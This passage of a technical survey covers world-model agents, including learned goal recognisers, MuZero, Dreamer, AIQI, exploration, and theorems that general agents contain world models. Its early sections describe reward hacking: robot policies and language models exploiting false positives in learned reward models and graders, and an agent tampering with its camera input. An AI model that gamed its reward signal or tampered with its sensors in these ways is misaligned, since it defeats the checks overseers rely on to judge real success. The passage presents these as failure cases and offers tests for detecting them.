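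Hibbard's difficulty remains when utility is defined over histories. "The diamond is in the box" is a claim about the world, so to state it as a function of percepts, someone has to specify which of the countless possible camera recordings show a diamond in a box.

### Learned recognisers of the goal

In practice, builders train a network to make that judgement. It can be a reward model, which takes a recording and an instruction and scores how well the attempt is going, or a goal classifier, which only labels whether the attempt has succeeded. The score gives the agent early feedback on its progress, but may also reward it for staying close without finishing. A classifier gives no reward for partial progress, so the agent may have to try for a long time before it learns anything, and a false positive brings the same reward as real success.

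An agent that searches for plans a neural network accepts can fail often even if the network is highly accurate. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, only one of which reaches the goal, and the network accepts that plan but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others. It then accepts about 11 plans, of which about ten fail. If the planner picks one of the accepted plans at random, it fails about 91% of the time, even though the network classifies about 99% of the plans correctly.

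Robot experiments show both kinds of trouble. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a general vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, with its own purpose-built one. The general models failed mainly because policies learned behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. The purpose-built model more often identified the task as unfinished, but its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from. All the models missed brief events, misjudged objects partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when objects were merely near each other or lined up.

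In the clearest case, *CriticHack* (2026) fine-tuned a robot's policy to open a particular drawer, using rewards from a learned model, Robometer. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the same training used the simulator's signal for task completion instead, only success increased. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer, and the effect also appeared on a physical robot.

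Robometer would have passed the two checks people usually use to decide whether to trust a reward model, since it distinguished successes from failures and success rose during training. The problem was how it scored different failures. Suppose doing nothing useful scores 0.2, opening the wrong drawer scores 0.6 and opening the right one scores 0.9. The ranking is correct, but training replaces useless attempts with attempts that open either the right drawer or the wrong one, because both score higher than 0.2.

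A recogniser's error matters only if the agent can bring about its trigger. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this for language models trained with automatic graders. A false positive triggered by "python" cut the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", that share levelled off at 64.3%. The models did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time, because it gave them too little advantage.

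### What a builder can check

The check in *CriticHack* needs only recordings of the untrained policy, so a builder can run it before training. The builder sorts the failures by kind and compares their scores. If attempts on the wrong object score well above attempts that achieve nothing, training will probably produce more of them. *CriticHack* also describes a repair that requires no labels. It redraws each recording with the objects that the instruction does not name put back in their places, and scores it again. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looks like one that achieved nothing. The repair removed the effect on both tasks tested and on the robot.

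Recordings of a weak policy can't reveal recogniser errors that only a stronger policy would reach. A builder can look for these errors by running the planner against the recogniser and having people inspect the highest-scoring plans, including those simulated only in the world model. During training, people or separate sensors should check whether a sample of attempts succeeded, and the builder should plot the results beside the recogniser's scores. Scores that rise while the success rate stays flat or falls are a warning sign. The builder should also break the results down by type of failure, because this comparison would have missed the problem in the drawer experiment, where the success rate was rising too.

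To test for tampering, the builder can reproduce Hibbard's switch in a simulator, for instance by letting the agent cover its camera or put a picture in front of it. An agent whose goal refers to the state of its model should expect a worse outcome from blocking the camera when it needs the camera to act well. If it assigns a higher value to blocking the camera, its goal still depends on its input.

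Each update of the world model calls for another round, because the recogniser may classify the new states differently. This takes little work if the builder has stored raw observations with human labels, since both versions can be run on the same recordings and the builder can look at every case where the result changes. It also helps to have people label situations that the old model could not tell apart, like the inner cells of the corridor. The old goal does not determine how to treat these differences, so someone has to decide what the agent was meant to do.

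## Choosing actions and exploring with a learned model

An agent with a predictor and a goal still has to choose its actions, and it can't examine every possible future as AIXI does. It can search a small share of those futures with its learned model, or use the model to practise beforehand. It can train a separate controller to extract what it needs from the model. It can also skip the search, predict the total reward that will follow each action, and take the action with the highest prediction.

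### MuZero: searching with a learned model

DeepMind's AlphaZero played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, but it needed the rules of each game to search ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. MuZero has three networks. The representation network turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network estimates the value of a hidden state and gives each action a probability of being the right choice.

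MuZero repeats the following steps:

1. It encodes the current observations as a hidden state, the root of a search tree.
2. It runs Monte Carlo tree search, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. The prediction network's probabilities guide the search towards promising actions, and its value for each new hidden state replaces the random play that MC-AIXI-CTW used.
3. It picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to how often the search tried each one.
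4. It stores the action, the reward and the results of the search.
5. For training, it takes a stored position and runs the dynamics network forward for five steps, using the actions it really took. It then adjusts all three networks together. The predicted rewards should match the observed ones, and the action probabilities should match the search's choices. The values should match the final result of a board game, or in Atari the next few rewards plus a later value estimate from the search.

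The search usually chooses better actions than the prediction network alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves the network and gives the next search better initial guesses. In line with the value-equivalence principle, the hidden state only has to support these predictions, so the networks don't have to reconstruct the screen.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score was 2,041%. The best earlier agent, R2D2, which has no model, reached 1,921%. MuZero needed 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames per second. A second version, which repeats the search on its past games with newer networks, reached 731% with 200 million frames, about 39 days of play.

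In Go, the trained model was accurate enough for long searches. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move but played as well as a program with the true rules when both had 10 seconds. In Atari, extra search helped little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate there. They also found that the prediction network played well without any real search, so it had probably already learned most of what search could add. Search still helped during training. When they replaced it with ordinary model-free learning in Ms. Pacman, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

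MuZero's model is deterministic. Its tree branches on actions but not on percepts, so it can't represent a plan such as "check the lamp, then go left if it is off". In the lamp example used earlier to explain AIXI, choosing at once is worth 0.80 and checking first is worth 0.90. Suppose MuZero has learned to follow the lamp. In its records, "left" after a check earned the reward 97% of the time, because it chose "left" only when the lamp was off. A search that looks two steps ahead will value "check, then left" at 0.97, so the agent would give up as much as 0.17 in reward to check the lamp, although checking adds only 0.10. This happens because, in the model, the agent's own choice counts as evidence about the lamp. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work and did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

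### Dreamer: practising inside the model

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, does most of its computation before it has to choose an action. *DiffDreamer* (2026), which adapts the method to fast-flying quadrotors, describes the third version. A recurrent network keeps a state with a deterministic part and a random part, so the same action can have several outcomes. From this state, the model reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue.

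Two further networks learn entirely from sequences that the model generates. An actor chooses the actions, and a critic estimates the total reward still to come. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the target for an imagined step $t$ as

$$V_t^\lambda=\hat r_t+\gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1})+\lambda\,V_{t+1}^\lambda\big),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $V(z_{t+1})$ is the critic's estimate for the next state. If $\lambda$ is 0, the target relies on the critic after a single step. If $\lambda$ is 1, it uses every imagined reward to the end of the sequence. At the textbook's default of 0.95, a reward 20 steps ahead counts for only 36% of its usual discounted weight, and the critic's estimates make up the difference. When the agent acts in the real environment, it runs the actor once and doesn't search.

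*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the real game during training. It first learned to predict the video that follows mouse and keyboard actions, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning in imagined sequences that started from recorded situations.

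The goal was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of its hour-long games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7% (7 of 1,000). An imitation agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the model improved on pure imitation of the same recordings, most of all on the harder steps. But the researchers gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks, so it did not work out the whole route to a diamond itself.

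A person also played inside the model to test its accuracy and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed or became unclear.

The model needed recorded actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video to get most of the benefit of having actions for all of them. The rest could be plain video, which is far easier to collect, so builders may find this result more useful than the diamond result.

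Later work has tried to keep the model accurate as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), World-VLA-Loop trains a robot's policy inside a video model, then uses the policy's new attempts to train the video model further. Horizon Imagination generates several future frames in parallel to make longer practice sequences feasible. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies learning that continues at test time, using three Dreamer designs that carry memory differently.

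### Schmidhuber's controller

MuZero and Dreamer use their models to simulate the future one step at a time. Schmidhuber (2015) argued in *On Learning to Think* that people instead plan by ignoring most details and reasoning about a few abstract events. He proposed a controller, $C$, that learns how to use a recurrent world model, $M$.

$M$ is trained to compress everything the agent has observed. Its score is the number of bits needed to describe $M$ plus the number needed to correct its prediction errors. $C$ is usually much smaller and has trainable connections to and from $M$. It can feed $M$ artificial inputs, read the activity they cause and use the result to choose an action. It can also block real observations while it does this. $M$'s weights stay fixed while $C$ learns to earn more reward, then $M$ trains again on the enlarged history.

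Schmidhuber's argument for this design comes from algorithmic information theory. Let $p$ be the program that $M$ has learned and $q$ a program that solves $C$'s task. If $M$ contains much of what the task requires, the shortest program that computes $q$ from $p$ will be much shorter than $q$. A search that tries short programs first takes time roughly proportional to $2^n$ to find a program of $n$ bits. If $q$ takes 60 bits from scratch but 30 bits given $p$, the search is about a billion times faster. For example, a model that has learned from videos of people putting toys in boxes should help a controller make a robot do the same.

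The saving depends on how easily $C$ can find the useful parts of $M$. Picking out one unit among a million takes about 20 bits, so a solution that needs three particular units takes about 60 bits, unless their positions follow a pattern. Schmidhuber accepts that the interface adds overhead and that $C$ may sometimes do better by ignoring $M$. His report contains no experiments. Dreamer 4 uses a limited form of the idea, in which the policy reads the internal state of a frozen world model during reinforcement learning but can't send the model queries of its own.

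### Self-AIXI and AIQI: predicting one's own returns

Genewein and colleagues proposed adding planning to a large predictor, but a universal agent can also rely on the predictor for planning. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps a mixture of environments and a mixture of policies that might describe its own behaviour. It uses both to estimate the return from each action, assuming it will then behave as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

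In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee drop the environment model. Their agent, AIQI, predicts only its own return, which is the total reward over the next $H$ steps. Its predictor is a Bayesian mixture of rules, each of which maps a history and an action to probabilities for the return. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

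The agent can't insert a return into its history at every step, because the return for the previous step depends on rewards it hasn't received yet. AIQI therefore inserts one only every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. It keeps $N$ separate predictors with staggered starting points, and at each step uses the one whose earlier returns are all complete.

Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, AIQI with suitable settings is "strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal", meaning that with probability 1, the value of its policy eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value and stays there. They first show that the predicted returns become correct for the policy the agent is following. If the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest true value, changing any single action can increase the value only slightly. Adding up these small possible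 gains over future steps limits how far the whole policy can fall short of the best one.

The proof does not establish how long this will take, and its settings are demanding. If returns range from 0 to 1, the discount is 0.99 and the tolerance is 0.1, the theorem requires a horizon of 917 steps, 10,000 levels of return and 1,307 separate predictors. Each predictor receives a new return only once every 1,307 steps. The agent may explore at most once in 10,000 steps on average.

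AIQI also learns less than AIXI from another player's records. Suppose pressing button 1 three times in a row gives a reward of 1, starting with button 1 and then pressing anything else gives 0, and starting with another button gives 0.3. If the recorded player completes the sequence only 15% of the times it starts with button 1, AIQI learns that starting with button 1 is worth 0.15 and avoids it. AIXI models the environment instead of the player's returns, so it can learn from the same records that three presses earn 1. Kim and Lee use an example of this kind to prove that AIQI can fail indefinitely when its experience comes from another policy.

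Kim and Lee compared AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, using context tree weighting as the predictor in both. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three. The comparison favoured AIQI, which doesn't plan, because it could learn for 100,000 steps while MC-AIXI-CTW stopped learning after 5,000. The researchers also cut MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations on the grid to 40 per decision, and they note that it can play optimally with far more computation. So the results show that AIQI needs little computation, but not that it learns better policies. The experiments also set $N$ equal to $H$, without the extra delay that the proof requires.

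### How model errors grow

A planner that simulates several steps feeds its own predictions back into the model, so early errors can affect everything that follows. Suppose the model predicts rewards correctly but its probabilities for the next state are off by up to $\epsilon$ in total variation, which means that no event's predicted probability differs from the true one by more than $\epsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, all future reward together is worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the value of a fixed policy. The next prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the values after it are off by at most $\delta$, so

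$$\delta\le\gamma\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\delta\Big),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\delta\le\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount of 0.99 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 99 on a scale of 100, which is almost no guarantee. To bring it down to about 1, the error at each step must be at most 0.0001.

This standard bound is up to twice as large as it needs to be here, because it keeps adding new errors even after the imagined future has gone completely wrong. But the error in the estimated value can still be large. Suppose that each step carries a 1% chance of falling into a pit that ends all reward, and the model leaves the pit out. The value computed from the model is 100, while the true value is $1/(1-0.99\times0.99)$, or about 50.

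Training on log loss doesn't guarantee the accuracy the bound requires. By Pinsker's inequality, a model whose log loss at one step is 0.001 bits above the minimum could be wrong by up to 0.019 in total variation. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.0001 would require a gap below about $3\times10^{-8}$ bits in every state the planner might reach, not just on average.

In practice, models with much larger errors can be useful. The bound assumes that a single wrong prediction can lose all future reward, but many mistakes are easy to recover from. If no mistake can lose more than 1 point, the same argument gives $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and an error of 0.01 per step adds up to only 0.99. Many errors also concern details that don't affect the reward, or raise the value of every action equally and leave the choice unchanged. An agent that plans again after each real percept can correct its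 predicted state before the errors build up. This may partly explain why PoE-World's planner could succeed with a model that was often wrong.

AIQI predicts the return directly, so it avoids the errors that build up in simulation, but it can still make a small mistake at every step. If each choice falls short of the best available return by 0.001 on a scale of 1, Kim and Lee's argument guarantees only that the total loss is at most $0.001/(1-0.99)$, or 0.1.

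### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value also favours plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 50, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 63 on average. With 10,000 plans, it rises to about 69, though every plan is still worth 50. If the model misses the danger in some plans, more search makes the agent more likely to choose one of them.

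*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this model exploitation. Dreamer's practice phase can also cause it, because the actor trains for thousands of steps to maximize the reward the model predicts. As the policy improves, it also visits new states, where a fixed simulator fails most often, according to the video survey.

Dreamer 4 has several defences. It adds a little noise to past frames, which makes the model less sensitive to flaws in the frames it generated. The training objective penalises the policy for moving far from its imitation of human players, so practice stays closer to situations in the recordings. Hafner and colleagues used extra recordings of successful play to train the policy and reward predictor. They did not use them to train the prediction of what happens next, because the extra successes would have made the model predict success too readily.

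AIXI's mixture offers a different kind of protection. Suppose a plan is worth 90 under a mistaken hypothesis with a weight of 0.05 and 50 under all the others. The plan is worth 52 under the mixture, so the mistake has little influence. An agent whose only model was the mistaken one would value the plan at 90. A few separately trained networks can provide some of the same protection, as long as they do not all make the same mistake.

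### Agents that predict themselves

AIQI's guarantee also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its hypotheses must include the correct predictor of its own returns. That predictor depends on how AIQI will act, which in turn depends on AIQI's predictions. MuZero's value network has a similar circularity. It trains on games that an older policy played, which is one reason to repeat the search on those games with newer networks. Dreamer's critic learns from sequences that the current actor generates, but the values it has to predict still change whenever the actor changes.

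A larger class of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem by itself. AIXI is missing from its own class because it can't be computed. Limiting computing time doesn't help, because an agent that considers only programs that run in under a second will usually take longer than a second to run them all, so it is missing from its own class too.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that removes this obstacle. It answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability above one half?", even about programs that consult the oracle. A program can be written to contradict the oracle by submitting this question about itself, then outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so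 the random answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to show that a class of predictors can contain the one AIQI needs, if AIQI can break ties at random. No computer can implement such an oracle, so the result shows that this grain-of-truth assumption is consistent, but not how to satisfy it. If the assumption holds, several interacting AIQI agents will also approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy.

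*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that contains the agent and everything else. If the hypothesis class includes the true universe, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even while other agents are learning. Two such agents can then form consistent predictions of each other, including predictions about each other's predictions.

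These agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, which can lead them to cooperate. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $5-4p$, so it cooperates when $p$ is above 5/7, even though the only Nash equilibrium in a single round is for both to defect.

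In the two-door example, a network trained on experts wrongly treated its own actions as evidence and became certain that the prize was behind whichever door it happened to choose. A correct self-model prevents this mistake, because an agent that knows it chose without information learns nothing about the prize from its choice. Without a grain of truth, the agent may see evidence where there is none. A builder who trains a network to predict actions and percepts together should therefore include records of the agent's own behaviour in the training data, and update them when its policy changes.

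### When a universal agent stops exploring

AIXI explores only when it expects the information gained to make up for any reward it gives up, and a bad prior can keep it from ever expecting this. Suppose an agent's usual action gives a reward of 0.6 in every cycle. Under its prior, trying anything else is equally likely to lead to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. The expected reward from trying something else is therefore 0.5 per cycle, so the agent keeps taking its usual action. Both hypotheses make the same predictions while it does so, so its experience never changes their weights. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some universal priors can trap AIXI in this way, even when the alternative is safe and better.

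Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), compared several ways of exploring in small mazes. The agent could see only whether the four adjacent tiles were walls, and had to find a tile that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. An approximation of AIXI largely stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. In a bigger maze, it settled on a poor reward tile and never found a better one.

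One alternative is to reward the agent for information gain, which is the fall in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. In the lamp example, checking the lamp has an expected gain of 0.36 bits. A screen that shows 16 random bits each cycle has a gain of zero, because every hypothesis predicts that the bits will be random. An agent that seeks surprising percepts would get a reward of 16 bits from the screen every cycle and might watch it forever. In one run, an agent that sought information explored over 90% of the maze within 440 cycles but ignored the reward tile it had found, because information was its only goal.

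BayesExp combines the two goals by acting like AIXI until the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, then seeking information for a while. Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the best policy for it before picking another. Both are weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning their average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero. In the mazes, however, Thompson sampling did worse than the AIXI approximation because it often picked a hypothesis that placed the reward more than six steps away, beyond its planning horizon. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time and could plan ten steps ahead.

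Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to tend to zero, not just its average. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can achieve this, or even guarantee a shortfall that stays below a quarter of the reward scale. To see the difficulty, suppose a button always gives a reward of 0.5. A lever gives nothing, except that in some worlds 40 pulls in a row after a certain date make it give 1 forever. The agent doesn't know the date, so a failed test doesn't rule out that the lever will work later.

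With a discount of 0.99 and values between 0 and 1, a failed test reduces the agent's value at the start of the test from 0.5 to 0.33. A deterministic agent that keeps testing forever falls short by 0.17 each time the lever doesn't work, and one that stops for good falls short by the same amount in a world where the lever starts working later. An agent that pulls the lever with a probability of 1% in each cycle avoids scheduled tests and loses very little at any moment. But the chance of 40 accidental pulls in a row is $10^{-80}$, so a guarantee that relies on random exploration and holds only eventually can be worthless within any real lifetime.

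Asymptotic optimality also does not require an agent to avoid disasters. It compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position. If the agent falls into a pit with no way out, even the best policy gets no reward from there, so the agent counts as optimal.

### Exploration bonuses for networks

A large network has no explicit list of weighted hypotheses, so an agent that uses one needs another way to estimate uncertainty. The usual solution is to add an exploration bonus to the reward.

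**Pseudo-counts.** An agent could give itself a bonus for states it has rarely visited, but two camera images are almost never identical. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Marc Bellemare and colleagues estimated the counts with a compression method related to context tree weighting. Let $\rho$ be the probability their density model gives to a picture, and $\rho'$ the probability it would give after seeing that picture once more. The pseudo-count is

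$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If the model only counted pictures, this formula would return the true count. For a picture seen in 3 of 10 frames, $\rho$ is 3/10 and $\rho'$ is 4/11, so the formula gives 3. If the model generalises, a new picture that resembles familiar ones also gets a high count. The researchers gave a deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action directly, a bonus that shrank as the pseudo-count grew. This improved exploration in several difficult Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge.

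The method combined a predictor from the universal-agent tradition with a deep network. It measures how familiar a picture is, not how well the agent understands its actions, so a lever the agent has seen a thousand times can count as familiar even if the agent has never pulled it. The density model also determines which pictures are treated as similar, so a new background colour may produce a larger bonus than a small but important key.

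**Prediction error.** Another method trains a network to predict the next observation and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong. This works with images and needs no counts, but random noise is always hard to predict, so the agent can keep watching it forever. Deepak Pathak and colleagues reduced the problem in 2017 by predicting only features that help identify which action the agent took. The agent then gets no reward for watching leaves blow in the wind, but it can still get stuck pressing a button that shows a new random picture on a screen each time.

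Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for improvement in its model instead of for prediction error. A hundred videos of falling apples are interesting until the model learns the law of gravity, which lets it compress them all. Random noise isn't interesting, because the model can't get better at compressing it. The agent has to measure how much each experience improved a large network, which takes a lot of computation, and that improvement is hard to separate from the effects of other training.

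**Ensembles.** An agent can train several networks from different starting weights or on different parts of its data, and reward itself for visiting places where their predictions disagree. If five networks all give an event a probability of 0.5, the event is probably random. If some give 0.1 and others 0.9, the agent has something to learn. The agent can also plan with one randomly chosen network for a while, as in Thompson sampling. But five networks are a very small sample of hypotheses, and they share a design and much of their data. They may all confidently make the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar place, and the agent then gets no bonus for going there.

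### How language-model agents explore

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the main recipe for language-model agents as using a pretrained predictor as the initial policy, then improving it with model-free reinforcement learning. The model explores mainly by randomly sampling different attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a batch of 64 will include a success only 0.6% of the time. When only success is rewarded, the model then usually has nothing to learn from. Pretraining helps because it makes sensible attempts far more likely than they would be with random actions, but it helps less in environments that people have rarely written about.

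A language-model agent can also design experiments by writing down two explanations of a game, working out where they differ and choosing an action that tests them. This resembles the search for information gain, but the usual recipe doesn't calculate that gain, and the agent can only test explanations it has thought of. An agent that kept several simulators in parallel, as Rodionov suggested, could look for a short sequence of actions on which their predictions differ and try it before planning for the reward.

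## Testing whether the combined agent has a world model and is general

A builder has to test whether the agent has a model of its environment separately from whether it does well in environments it has never met. An agent can have an accurate model of one game and still be unable to play the next, while another may do well in many games although nobody can find a model inside it.

Researchers disagree on what counts as having a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term can mean a predictor of what happens next, a video generator, a learned simulator, or a model that predicts observations and actions together. Some tests check only whether predictions are correct, while others check for a consistent map or mechanism behind them. A network that predicts very well can still fail the second kind.

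### A theorem about agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach enough different long goals, an outsider can work out the environment's rules from the agent's choices alone. This limits the hope that a general agent can do without a world model, which AIQI raises by choosing its actions without simulating the environment.

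The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes each state in full. There must be at least two actions, and some sequence of actions must lead from any state to any other, which excludes traps like the hell in Hutter's example. The agent takes a goal as input and never acts at random. A goal is a list of subgoals to reach in order, each to be reached now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also combine several such lists, in which case completing any one of them is enough. The depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest list. For every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate.

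To see how the recovery works, suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and we want to find this number by watching only what the agent chooses. We give it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- wave first, then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most $k$ times
- nod first, then press the button ten times, with the door opening more than $k$ times

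The agent can't influence the door, so it can only bet on the more likely outcome, and its first action shows which outcome it chose. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so the agent should nod for $k=2$ and wave for $k=3$. It switches from nodding to waving at the median number of openings. The procedure subtracts one half from this $k$ and divides by the number of presses, which gives an estimate of $(3-0.5)/10=0.25$. With 100 presses, the switch comes at $k=30$ and the estimate is 0.295.

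An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, but not by much. With a failure rate of 0.2, it must still switch at three in the ten-press example. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could switch at two or three. In general, if $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the recovered one, then

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal made from a series of 100 presses has depth 201. With $\delta=0.1$ and $P=0.5$, the error is at most 0.053. Reducing this bound to a tenth requires goals about a hundred times as deep.

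These bets can fail to show whether an agent knows about rare events. If the door opens only once in 1,000 presses, the chance of any opening in 100 presses is about 0.095, so an agent that thinks the door never opens still makes the right choice in every bet. An agent needs to know about such an event only if it can reach deeper goals, but a 1-in-1,000 chance of a bad fall may matter a great deal over a long life.

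Richens and colleagues proved that we can't draw any definite conclusion about the transition probabilities from the behavior of an agent that cares only about the next state, even if the agent is perfect. For example, if every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For example, we could ask the agent to choose between "the door opens on the next press" and "the door stays shut for the next $k$ presses". If the door opens with probability 0.30 on each press, it stays shut with probability 0.70 for one press, 0.49 for two, 0.34 for three and 0.24 for four. The agent therefore switches from the second option to the first at $k=4$, which places the true probability of opening between 0.28 and 0.32.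 Comparing longer runs of successes and failures narrows the range.

The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions with randomly generated rules. The researchers gave each agent between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, trained ten agents for each amount, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. Richens and colleagues report these average errors:

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
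|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the recovery still worked fairly well. Beyond depth 50, using deeper goals hardly reduced the error, but giving the agents more experience did. This suggests that most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned, not from the recovery procedure.

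However, the agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment shows that the recovery procedure can extract a model from an agent built to use one, using only the agent's choices. It provides no evidence about networks trained without a model.

### How much the theorem proves

The proof by Richens and colleagues supports the claim that no method of training a general agent can avoid learning the information in a world model. This is narrower than their conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents. They acknowledge that an agent need not plan with the model that its choices encode. For example, an enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without simulating the environment.

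The goals in the proof are also unusual, because they resemble bets on how often something will happen. A driver who can reach any address in a city may never have learned to bet on whether more than 30 of the next 100 traffic lights will be green. An agent that does well at such bets obviously knows the probabilities, so the proof's relevance to general agents depends largely on whether we expect them to be good at these bets. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would work too, but they have not identified them.

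*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the demands on the agent. Even a goal as short in English as "at most three openings in ten presses" joins 176 separate lists of outcomes in the formal language. Cifuentes shows that goals joining only two lists are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$.

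He also extends the theorem to agents that act at random. Their failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing and flips a coin between the two bets still wins at least half as often as the best possible agent. The guarantee is somewhat weaker for these agents, with the error bound for 100 trials at $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$ rising from 0.053 to about 0.08.

Cifuentes's third extension covers environments that the agent sees only in part, as an agent with a camera would. The goals still refer to the hidden states, however, so the agent can reach one without knowing it. Because the theorem sets no time limit, acting at random until the required events happen works as well as any other strategy, and the only decision that matters is the first bet. He says that if the goals referred to observations instead, the agent might not need to know the hidden world. If every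 state looks the same, for example, knowing the hidden states would not help the agent reach its goals. Which transitions an outsider could then recover is an open question.

A general agent also can't meet the theorem's condition at every depth unless it is perfect. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show this in *World Models in Pieces* for agents that choose by the current state and goal, without using the earlier history. Whatever the fixed standard, an imperfect agent of this kind will fall below it on some deep enough goal. For example, if an agent's chance of completing one subgoal is 1% below the best possible, its chance of completing 69 such subgoals in a row is about half the best possible.

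Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ successes in $n$ trials, and prove that

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P),$$

where $\delta$ now covers only the goals that test this transition. For 100 trials, $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.008, whereas the earlier theorem gives 0.050. This suits agents whose success depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. The catch is that the procedure takes the true probability as an input, to check that it falls in the range implied by the agent's choices. A builder can use it in a simulator, or wherever measuring the true frequency is practical.

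All these results assume that the agent receives many different goals, but AIXI and AIQI each maximise a single reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that a policy optimal for one reward does not contain full information about its environment, so the theorem does not show that AIQI must hold a complete hidden model.

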